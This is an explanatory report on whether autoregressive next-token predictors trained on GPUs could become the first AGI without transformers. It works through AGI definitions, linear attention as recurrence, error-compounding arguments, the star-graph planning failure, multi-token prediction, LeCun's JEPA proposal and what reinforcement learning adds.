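# Whether next-token predictors trained on GPUs can reach AGI without transformers, and without brain-inspired, optical, quantum or symbolic designs

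## The prediction and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly every cognitive task a skilled person can, including learning new ones. The systems that come closest in 2026 are large language models, which are neural networks trained on many thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) to predict the next piece of a text, and then trained further on problems with checkable answers. Most are based on the transformer, a network design from 2017. Researchers disagree about which parts of this approach matter. Some think the transformer is the obstacle. Others think that predicting text can't lead to AGI, or that AGI will need chips that imitate neurons, computing with light, quantum computers, or explicit logical rules.

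The prediction is that the first AGI will be a model that predicts a sequence one piece at a time and trains on today's kind of chip. Under this prediction, the model does not have to be a transformer, and it will not need brain-like learning or hardware, an optical or quantum computer, or separate machinery for symbolic reasoning.

That sentence packs together three claims that can come apart:

- The *necessity reading*: AGI does not require a transformer. Some other network could get there too, whatever the labs happen to build.
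- The *no-transformer reading*: the first AGI will in fact contain no transformer. This is a bet about history.
- The *recipe reading*: next-piece prediction, followed by practice for reward, on GPUs, is enough, whatever layers the network has inside.

If a lab built an undisputed AGI that was an ordinary transformer made with the ordinary recipe, the no-transformer reading would be false and the recipe reading true. The necessity reading would remain as uncertain as before, because one success with a transformer doesn't show whether a different network could also have succeeded.

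The readings therefore need different kinds of evidence. Experiments that train transformer-free models at increasing sizes bear on the necessity reading, as do proofs about what such models can compute. The relevant evidence for the no-transformer reading is what labs are building, which designs run fast on existing chips, and what forecasters and investors expect. Advocates of the rival approaches (brain-like learning, neuron-like chips, optical processors, quantum computers and symbolic systems) dispute the recipe reading when they make the strong claim that the recipe lacks something essential.

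The whole prediction has no obvious author. The closest match is probably *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, an essay that a writer using the name porby posted in September 2022. Porby called the dominance of transformers "an opportunistic accident" because they came early and were easy to train in parallel, so everyone adopted them. Porby also gave a probability of more than 90% that current hardware is sufficient for AGI, given the right software. But porby also wrote in the essay that "Single token prediction is not the endgame of intelligence", which a supporter of this prediction would be unlikely to say.

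Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defends a view close to the recipe reading. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still holds what he called in 2017 the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis. It says that clever new methods matter little next to about seven things: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps producing gains as it scales, and a couple of tricks for numerical stability. The list includes no particular network design, though Amodei did not go on to predict that transformers would disappear.

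Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* distinguishes two well-known sceptics by how much of the current approach they would change. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still come from deep learning, but not from large language models. Gary Marcus expects deep learning to need combining with something else. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, describes a second split, between sceptics who blame the network's structure and those who blame the way it learns. The first criticism is compatible with the prediction, which allows a new structure, but the second challenges the recipe reading.

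### How the recipe works

A token is one unit of the sequence that a model reads and predicts: a piece of a word, a byte, a patch of an image, an action. The model's job, as Chedid (2026) sets it out in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, is to estimate the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. An *autoregressive predictor* is a model that produces a whole sequence this way, one token at a time. What licenses it is the chain rule of probability:

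p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This identity holds for any probability distribution over sequences, so predicting one token at a time doesn't by itself rule out any pattern in the data. The identity also doesn't depend on what kind of network supplies the probabilities.

Training uses the cross-entropy loss to measure how wrong the model is. The loss is the average, over the text, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For the three-token text "Dogs chase cats", a model might give "Dogs" a probability of 1/8 as the first token, "chase" 1/4 after "Dogs", and "cats" 1/2 after "Dogs chase". By the chain rule, the whole text has probability 1/64. In base-2 logarithms, the three tokens contribute 3, 2 and 1 bits, for a total of 6 bits and a loss of 2 bits per token. If the model had given "cats" a probability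 of only 1/1024, that token would have contributed 10 bits. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower the loss.

Now for the transformer's special ingredient. In an attention layer, the network turns each token into three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the current token is looking for, the keys for what each token has on offer, and the values for the information itself. The formula is

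Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. Here is one step of it. Stand at the token "cats", let d be 4, and say the query for "cats" has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the keys of "Dogs", "chase" and "cats". Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. Softmax then raises e to each of these (7.39, 2.72 and 1) and divides by the sum, which leaves weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were the plain numbers 10, 20 and 30 (in a real model they are vectors too), the layer's output at "cats" would be 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30, or about 14.2. "Dogs" contributes with the most weight because its key matched best.

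When a fourth token arrives, the model scores its query against every earlier key. So the model has to keep all the old keys and values in a store called the KV cache, which grows with the text. A transformer is a stack of attention layers alternating with small feed-forward networks, which process each token separately.

Pretraining, the first and usually largest training stage, lowers the prediction loss on trillions of tokens. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows, the model writes many attempts at a task such as a maths problem, a checker marks them, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Amodei told Patel that results on maths contests improve steadily with the logarithm of RL training time, and that Anthropic sees the same across a wide variety of other tasks.

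OpenAI, in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, likewise credits its September 2026 model to pretraining, RL and work on alignment (getting a model to behave as intended). A prediction that allowed only pretraining would therefore not describe the leading systems of 2026. It makes more sense to allow RL, since a model trained with RL still writes one token at a time, so it is still an autoregressive predictor.

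GPUs suit the arithmetic above because nearly all of it is multiplying large tables of numbers, which breaks up into a huge number of small multiply-and-add steps that don't depend on each other. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that do these steps at the same time. According to Porby's essay, training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. One A100 (a GPU from the same year) would have needed about 761 months for that, so a lab would instead use a thousand of them for about a month. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

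Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs. They differ from GPUs in layout, but they are also digital chips for multiplying matrices, so TPUs and similar chips count as GPUs here. If Google reached AGI first, its use of TPUs would not make the prediction false.

### What counts as AGI

AGI has several fairly precise definitions, but they disagree on points that matter for this prediction. At the Astra launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached AGI. One of the experts who answered in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* replied that nobody can judge such a claim because no definition is stable enough to judge it against, which slightly overstates the problem.

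Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and then proposed a set of levels. A system is an "Emerging" AGI if it is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. It is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of those tasks, and "Expert" if it reaches the 90th. They think "Competent" fits most older uses of the term "AGI". They rated the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging", and according to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update of their paper did not raise that rating.

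Morris and colleagues' first principle is to define AGI by capabilities, not processes. The 1997 article that first used the term defined AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Read strictly, a definition like that could make brain-like design necessary by stipulation, leaving no empirical question about whether AGI needs it. Morris and colleagues argue instead that the success of transformers without human-like learning suggests that strictly brain-based processes are not required.

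*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
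|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still showed only these two models. So there is no official score for Astra or any other 2026 model, and the 57% can't be taken as the state of the art.

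*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with using a list of abilities that psychologists fixed in advance, so a developer can't pass by excelling on a favourable subset. The equal weights have drawn more criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that averaging lets a strong ability hide a missing one. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would score 90% and seem close to AGI, whereas a geometric mean would give it zero. But the official bar is 100%, so averaging distorts the impression of progress more than the final verdict.

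**Long-term learning.** The definitions start to affect the answer at that row of zeros. The memory-storage tests involve simple tasks, such as recalling an address from earlier in the day or applying the format the team agreed on this week. A model whose weights stay fixed after training can't do these tasks on its own, but it can if its designers add a notebook or a search over past conversations.

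Reynolds thinks a notebook and similar devices only imitate persistence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes learning and memory among its ten faculties. It would test the system as a whole, including built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues concede that the intelligence we credit to a model then depends on the software around it.

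*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how Astra did when ARC Prize tested it on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own visible notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did very well on that measure, needing fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize nonetheless does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are closed-ended, unlike the world. Astra also did not retain what it learned in a game. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, calls Astra an AGI by Forrester's own criteria but notes that the learning "dies with the run".

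So if AGI requires lasting learning inside the model, the recipe as these systems implement it is still incomplete, and reaching AGI depends mainly on methods for learning after deployment. If a whole system, including its notes and tools, can count as AGI, the gap is much smaller and could already be closed.

**Physical work.** Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both leave out physical ability, the latter deliberately. The model of human abilities behind the Hendrycks list includes smell, touch and movement, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains that the list drops. Other measures of AGI include physical ability. One of Marcus's five tests is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensorimotor ability half of its generality score, so a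 system with a perfect mind and no body gets 0.5 out of 1. By that standard no chatbot is near AGI, and the recipe reading would have to be about robots.

In this report, as in most definitions, AGI means a system that can do nearly every cognitive task a skilled person can, including learning new tasks. It does not have to do physical tasks such as cooking.

### What counts as a transformer

It sounds easy to check whether an AGI is a transformer. It isn't, and the reason is a small piece of algebra.

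Softmax attention weights each earlier value by the exponential of a dot product, then divides by the sum of the weights. *Linear attention*, in its simplest form, drops both the exponential and the division. Write q, k and v for the query, key and value at each position. The output at position t is then

oₜ = Σ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ, summed over all i up to t.

That is recognisably attention: compare the query with every key, and mix the values accordingly. But the query is the same in every term, so it can come outside the sum:

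oₜ = Sₜ qₜ, where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ.

This is a recurrent layer, meaning one that stores information about past tokens in a fixed-size memory, here S, and updates it at each token, so the old keys and values are no longer needed.

For example, suppose three tokens have keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and values 10, 20 and 30, and the current query is (2, 1). Computed as attention, the dot products are 2, 1 and 3, and the output is 2 × 10 + 1 × 20 + 3 × 30 = 130. Computed as recurrence, the same layer's memory goes from (10, 0) to (10, 20) to (40, 50), and the output is again 40 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 130. Softmax attention can't be computed this way, because the exponential of a dot product doesn't split exactly into a query part and a key part of finite size, so a transformer needs a growing cache.

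Manifold's prediction market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood near even odds in February 2026. Under its rules, a model is a transformer if attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing between tokens. A model is not a transformer if its main mixing mechanism is recurrence or a state-space layer, which is closely related to recurrence. The layer in the example above meets both definitions.

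For hybrids, which combine both kinds of layer, attention must account for more than half of the mixing, measured by parameter count. A hybrid with three linear-attention layers for every softmax layer, all the same size, is 100% attention if linear attention counts as attention and 25% if it doesn't. If the matter stays unclear, the tie-breaker is how the developers market the model.

Other attempts have problems too. A trader in another Manifold market, on whether the first robotic AGI will have a transformer-like design "at its core", asked what the core is when a transformer is one part among several. A third market, *Are Transformers "the last technology to do all of ML" (before AGI)?*, has separate answers for breakthroughs that build on transformers and for models that replace them. But its examples of replacements are Mamba, which is a different kind of layer, and diffusion, which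 is a different way of generating data. Many diffusion models contain a transformer.

The clearest way to separate these architectures is by whether their memory grows with the text. From here on, "attention" without a qualifier means softmax attention, whose memory grows, and linear attention counts as a recurrent layer because its memory doesn't. A *pure recurrent model* has no softmax attention. This makes the no-transformer reading quite demanding. If the first AGI is a hybrid with a handful of softmax layers, the prediction that it contains none will be wrong, even if recurrent layers do most of the computation. Such a hybrid would partly support the necessity reading, because it would show that AGI is possible with much less attention, though not that it is possible with none.

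### Necessary, sufficient, cheaper

A thing is *necessary* for AGI if AGI is impossible without it. It is *sufficient* if it is enough to reach AGI, given what else is available. A design is *more efficient* if it achieves the same result with less energy, money, data or time. People often confuse these terms, usually by treating a more efficient design as a necessary one.

According to ARC Prize, Astra's run that scored 99.9% on the puzzle games cost about $19,000. The test's designers also estimated that the energy a human brain uses on one attempted game would cost about 0.067 cents at electricity prices. The ratio between these figures means little, because the first is the price of computing for a whole test set and the second is the price of energy for a single game. Even so, the brain is clearly far more efficient, which is a good reason to study brains and maybe to build chips like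 them. But this doesn't show that a GPU can't play the games, because Astra has already played them.

The same slide happens with data. Patel put to Amodei an objection he associates with the RL pioneer Rich Sutton, that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and custom practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet, so the labs must be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed that models see trillions of words and people don't, and called that a genuine puzzle, but he doubted that it matters. His position is logically consistent, because needing more data rules out a method only if nobody can supply it.

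A design counts as sufficient here only if someone could plausibly obtain the money and chips it needs. One that needed a thousand times all the GPUs on Earth would not count, even if it would work in principle. Cost also directly affects the no-transformer reading, even where it doesn't affect the other two, because labs are racing, and a design that reaches AGI for a tenth of the price has a decent chance of getting there first.

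## How next-token prediction produces general abilities, and where it may fail

Under the recipe reading, next-token prediction, followed by reinforcement learning, must be able to give a model nearly every cognitive skill. A phone keyboard also predicts the next word, but no one expects it to do physics, because its predictions don't have to be nearly as good.

### Prediction and understanding

In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) hides one symbol in a proof from Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. A mathematician can see at once that the symbol must name a point. The surrounding paragraph doesn't settle which point, but a reader who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be nearly certain.

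Suppose the next token in a proof names a point, and three points would fit. A reader who can't follow the proof gives each a probability of 1/3, for a loss of 1.58 bits, while a reader who can follow it gives the right one 99%, for a loss of about 0.01 bits. So lowering the loss on tokens like this one pushes a network towards learning to follow the proof, unless it finds an easier way to predict them. Williamson concludes that a system very good at next-token prediction must have some sort of understanding. That seems right for a near-perfect predictor, but it leaves open how much understanding a real network gains, because most tokens are easy to guess from grammar and few depend on understanding.

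The same arithmetic links prediction to compression. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, worked out how much a message can be shortened by using its regularities. The best code uses −log₂ p bits for a token that the predictor gave probability p, which equals the token's contribution to the loss. A model with a loss of 2 bits per token on a text could therefore compress that text to about 2 bits per token, and a better predictor would produce a smaller file.

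Rules tend to compress data better than lists do. A table of all the products of two four-digit numbers has 81 million entries, while the method for multiplying them fits on a page. In language, a list of phrases already seen very quickly fails to cover new text. Williamson reports that Google found no page containing the words "tickled an echidna", so a model that only counted word sequences would have no count for that one. To predict the next word there, a model must have learned something more general about tickling, echidnas or English.

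### Chain of thought as extra computation

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun objected that a language model uses the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. The premise is correct, since a network with 92 layers runs all 92 for each token. In one pass, it can't finish a calculation that needs more sequential steps than its layers can carry out.

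But LeCun also notes that the total computation is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer. This suggests that the remedy is to let the model write more tokens. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate results before its answer. Each result goes back in as input, so the next pass can continue from it. With a hundred tokens of intermediate work, the 92-layer network can apply up to 9,200 layers in sequence.

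*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) tests small models on a task where this helps a lot: finding the cheapest route through a graph arranged in layers. With 3 nodes in each of 10 layers, and links from every node to all the nodes in the next layer, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. A model that writes down the cheapest way to reach each node needs only 30 entries, because each layer's costs follow from the layer before. (Oddly, the models took more readily to inefficient working than to efficient working, so a network won't necessarily prefer the shortest method.)

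*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that, in principle, even a linear next-token predictor can learn a good approximation of any function that a computer can compute efficiently, if it is trained on a suitable dataset for that function. A linear predictor only takes weighted sums of its input and picks the token with the highest score. It has no attention and no hidden layers.

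The exclusive-or function (XOR) shows why intermediate tokens help. XOR takes two bits, a and b, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No single weighted sum with a cut-off can compute it, but two in sequence can. The first produces an intermediate token, c, which is 1 if a + b > 1.5, meaning that both bits are 1. The second produces the answer, which is 1 if a + b − 2c > 0.5. For a = b = 1, c is 1 and the second sum is 0, so the answer is 0. For a = 1 and b = 0, c is 0 and the second sum is 1, so the answer is 1. One can write any efficient program as a list of such steps, with one token for each.

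Malach acknowledges that the training data must contain the intermediate tokens, not just inputs and final answers. This shifts the difficulty from learning to obtaining the data. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task needs its *length complexity*. A short script can generate the worked steps for arithmetic, but nobody has a file of worked steps for running a company or founding a branch of mathematics. If any computer program could be an AGI, the theorem shows that a suitable dataset for AGI exists, but not that anyone could obtain it.

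In Malach's experiment, a network with 775 million parameters and no attention learned to multiply two four-digit numbers from worked examples. It got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, equalling a transformer with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained for arithmetic. GPT-4 got 5.3% at the time. On this one narrow task, the worked steps in the training examples mattered far more than the architecture.

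### Whether errors compound

LeCun's best-known argument concerns length. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course. Then an answer of n tokens is right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time, a 500-token answer 0.7% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. Real models write working programs of that length far more often than this, so the calculation doesn't describe them.

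*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the interview.

Even with all three in place, the formula doesn't set a fixed ceiling. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange it to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to half. With accuracy p per step, the number is ln(0.5) / ln(p), or about 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each of these improvements in accuracy is less than one percentage point but makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so the argument works only if error rates stop falling.

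Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the error rate isn't constant across tokens, because only about 5–10% of tokens are real decisions and the rest follow almost automatically from what came before. If a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 decisions, each with a 1% error rate, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99⁹⁰, or 40%. It would be one in 23,000 if every token had that error rate. But if decisions remain 9% of the text, the chance falls to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. The argument by Arbuzov and colleagues therefore holds for long texts only if the number of decisions grows more slowly than the text, and they concede that they haven't fitted their model to data.

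Errors can accumulate faster when they are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many short words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, which had to answer without writing out any working, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the conversation to vary the number of mistakes in the model's earlier answers. Models made more new mistakes when their earlier answers contained more, and this was true of larger models too. This is natural for a text predictor, since text full of errors usually continues with more errors.

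Chain of thought removed the habit. Models trained with RL to reason before answering were unaffected by their earlier mistakes. When asked to do many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 without chain of thought failed at four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. These models date from late 2024 and 2025 and are now well behind the frontier.

The assumption that nothing repairs an error matters most. Miranda suggests modelling the process with two states, on track and off track, with some chance of returning. If a model goes off track on 1% of steps and recovers on 20% of the steps when it is off, the chance that it is on track levels off at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the output gets. Miranda proposes testing which model fits real systems better but doesn't report a result. If errors could never be repaired, it wouldn't matter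 when they happened. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) provides indirect evidence that timing does matter, because it injected mistakes into chains of reasoning and found that late ones did much more harm than early ones.

An error must be detected before it can be repaired. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) cites growing evidence that models are poor at correcting themselves without an outside signal, and suggests that stronger models make deeper mistakes, which are harder to fix. Compilers, test suites and proof checkers supply such a signal.

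Voting can sometimes keep a model's errors from ruining a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into tiny steps and samples answers to each step until one answer leads by k votes. Suppose 10% of the samples are wrong, independently, and in the worst case all the wrong ones agree. The wrong answer then wins a step with probability of about (0.1/0.9)ᵏ. For k = 8 that is one in 43 million, which leaves a 98% chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. The k required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This method works for tasks that split into small steps with one right answer each, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

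The formula is a good reason to give autoregressive models working space and something to check their work against, but it is weak evidence that they must fail at long tasks.

### The star graph

The last few paragraphs covered occasional errors by an accurate next-token predictor, but training can also fail to produce an accurate predictor in the first place. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a puzzle on which this happens. In a star graph, several arms run outwards from a central start node. The model reads a shuffled list of links, the start and the goal, and has to write out the path from start to goal. For example, if the links are 3→9, 7→5, 5→2 and 7→3, the start is 7 and the goal is 2, the answer is 7, 5, 2.

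The easy method is to work backwards, from 2 to 5 and then from 5 to 7. But in ordinary training the model predicts each token of the answer given the correct earlier tokens, which is called *teacher forcing*. Given the 5, the model can find the 2 by looking up the link that starts at 5, without using the goal. On a long arm this shortcut works for every node after the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues.

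Once the network has learned the shortcut, only predicting the first node after the start can train it to trace the path back from the goal. If it gets even one backward step wrong, its guess at that first node is no better than chance, so training can't improve the method one step at a time.

The researchers trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which is a recurrent model, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training examples but picked an arm at random on new graphs of the same shape, scoring about 50% with two arms and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed that node's arm to its end. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level result. Mamba failed as well, so replacing attention doesn't help, and the result challenges the recipe reading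 rather than the transformer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two fixes. When they trained models to write the path in reverse, from goal to start, even small models learned the task. They also replaced the correct earlier tokens with dummy ones, which makes the shortcut impossible. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but the models usually couldn't fit even the training data.

They conjectured that the failure would extend to richer tasks, such as planning a story whose ending depends on its backstory. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes this. In Frydenlund's experiments, small models learned the task with ordinary next-token training after any of several modest changes: hiding some of the earlier tokens, mixing arms of different lengths, or sometimes asking for a path to a node partway along the arm. These changes all give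 the model easier versions of the problem to practise on, such as tracing back one link before tracing back four. Real text is full of easy versions of hard problems, so the original puzzle is probably unusual in having none. But all of Frydenlund's fixes stopped working as the graphs grew, and it is still not known why.

Chain of thought is another solution, since a model can first write the path backwards and then reverse it. Frydenlund found that models learned this easily when the training data included the reversed path. When the data only had them list the arm's nodes in any order, they didn't learn to work backwards, which would have made the task simple.

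The industry has adopted *multi-token prediction* as the fix. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi et al., 2024) describes a model with one shared body and several output heads. At each position, the first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on, and the training loss is the sum of their errors. After training, the extra heads can be discarded or used to draft tokens ahead, which speeds up generation.

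Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested multi-token prediction on star graphs with two arms of five nodes. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. They also worked out why it helps in a simpler case, a two-layer transformer with arms so short that the goal is two tokens ahead. The second head has to predict the goal, which is easy to learn because the goal is in the prompt, and this trains the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer then only has to find which node links to it. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition holds, accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 87% with seven-token prediction. On Countdown, where the model combines numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

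The gains are smaller outside puzzles. Compared with ordinary training, Gloeckle and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on one coding test and 17% more on another, but their smallest models did worse. On multiple-choice language tests, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four lowered scores slightly. The method also doesn't fully solve the star graph. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model with four heads failed on graphs with five arms of five nodes, while a model that learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear got every graph right.

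*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps multi-token prediction from the previous DeepSeek model, and *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next as other large models that use DeepSeek's version. These models are still autoregressive because each token depends on all the earlier ones, whereas text diffusion models fill in many positions together. A supporter of the recipe reading can fairly treat multi-token prediction as a better training loss for the same kind of model.

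### Predicting representations instead of tokens

LeCun wants a larger change. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he describes a camera panning across a room. A model might predict that a wall will come into view, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet. A text model can handle uncertainty by giving a probability to each of a limited set of tokens, but nobody knows a good way to do that for every possible frame of video. He says he and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying to get useful representations of the world by predicting pixels, and failed.

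His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, an encoder, turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers called a representation. An encoder does the same for the hidden part, y. A third network, the predictor, tries to get from the first representation to the second, and training reduces the distance between its guess and the real thing:

loss = ‖predictor(encoder(x)) − encoder(y)‖²

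Because the encoders learn too, they can learn to leave out the carpet, but also everything else. If they turn every video into the same list of numbers, the predictions are perfect but useless. One way to prevent this *collapse* is to add a term to the loss that keeps the representations varied. Meta's JEPA models for video instead encode the hidden part with a copy of the first encoder. The loss doesn't adjust this copy directly, and the copy follows the original only slowly.

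To answer a question, LeCun's proposed system would start with a rough representation of an answer, score it, and adjust it step by step until the score stops improving. It would then turn the final representation into words with a simple decoder, which LeCun expects to be autoregressive.

The main result so far is in robotics. Transformer reports that a robot running V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, moved particular objects on command although it had never seen them before. V-JEPA 2 is a *world model*, meaning that it predicts the effects of actions. According to the same article, planning with such models is still limited to fairly short and specific tasks. Brown University (2026) reports that in a talk, LeCun called the belief that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", and that his new company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion by April 2026. However,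 no JEPA system has come close to the general abilities of the leading language models.

LeCun also compares amounts of data. A language model's training text comes to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, and he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much. According to the commentary in *Highlights*, a lower estimate for the optic nerve would cut the ratio to about five. With either ratio, this is an argument against training on text alone. The prediction allows tokens that stand for image patches or actions, so LeCun could be right about the data and the prediction could still hold without JEPA.

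His 2024 claim that language models "certainly can't plan" now looks wrong, given how well GPT-6 Astra did on ARC Prize's puzzle games. But his proposed alternative may still be better, particularly for robots.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) combines the two ideas by training a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. For every shape of star graph tested, the model solved close to 100% of the graphs, and it predicted ordinary next tokens as well as a standard model. If the first AGI gains its abilities this way, it will still write one token at a time, and the recipe reading will need only a small amendment. If the first AGI is a pure JEPA system that plans in representation space, the recipe reading will be false. The no-transformer reading could then be true or false, because a JEPA encoder can be a transformer.

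### What reinforcement learning adds

Malach's theorem needs training text that contains the intermediate steps, and people mostly publish the finished proof and throw away the scribbles. RL gets round this to some extent. The model writes its own steps, and the checker only has to recognise a correct final answer. In the simplest version of RL, each attempt changes the weights in proportion to

R · Σ ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

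Here y is the text the model wrote, R is the reward, and ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to make a token more likely. If y were a page from the internet and R were always 1, this would be the pretraining update. RL therefore changes which text the model learns from and how much each piece counts, but not how the model writes. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that the standard RL methods still update the model token by token, and treats this as a limitation to overcome.

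Strictly speaking, a model trained with RL after pretraining is no longer a next-token predictor. After pretraining, the model's probabilities estimate how a text would continue. Williamson compares a model at this stage to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, with lies and insults as likely in its output as they are online. After RL, a high probability means that a token tends to lead to reward, and it no longer predicts any outside text. The model is still autoregressive, which is all the recipe reading requires. People who dismiss current systems as "just predicting the next token" are describing only the first stage of their training.

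RL also avoids the earlier problem with teacher forcing, which gives the model only correct beginnings to continue. During RL, the model continues from its own text, mistakes included, and gets more reward when it detects them. This is a plausible reason why the reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' test were not thrown off by their own errors, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

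Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether RL creates new abilities or only brings out those the model gained in pretraining. They usually test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem, before and after RL. Suppose the pretrained model solves a problem on 2% of attempts and the RL-trained one on 80%. The pretrained model has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so it could already find the solution, even though the jump to 80% looks like a new ability. Sceptics point to experiments in which the pretrained model catches up with the RL-trained one, or even overtakes it, when both get hundreds of attempts. The other side points to longer RL runs, after which models solved problems that the pretrained model never solved.

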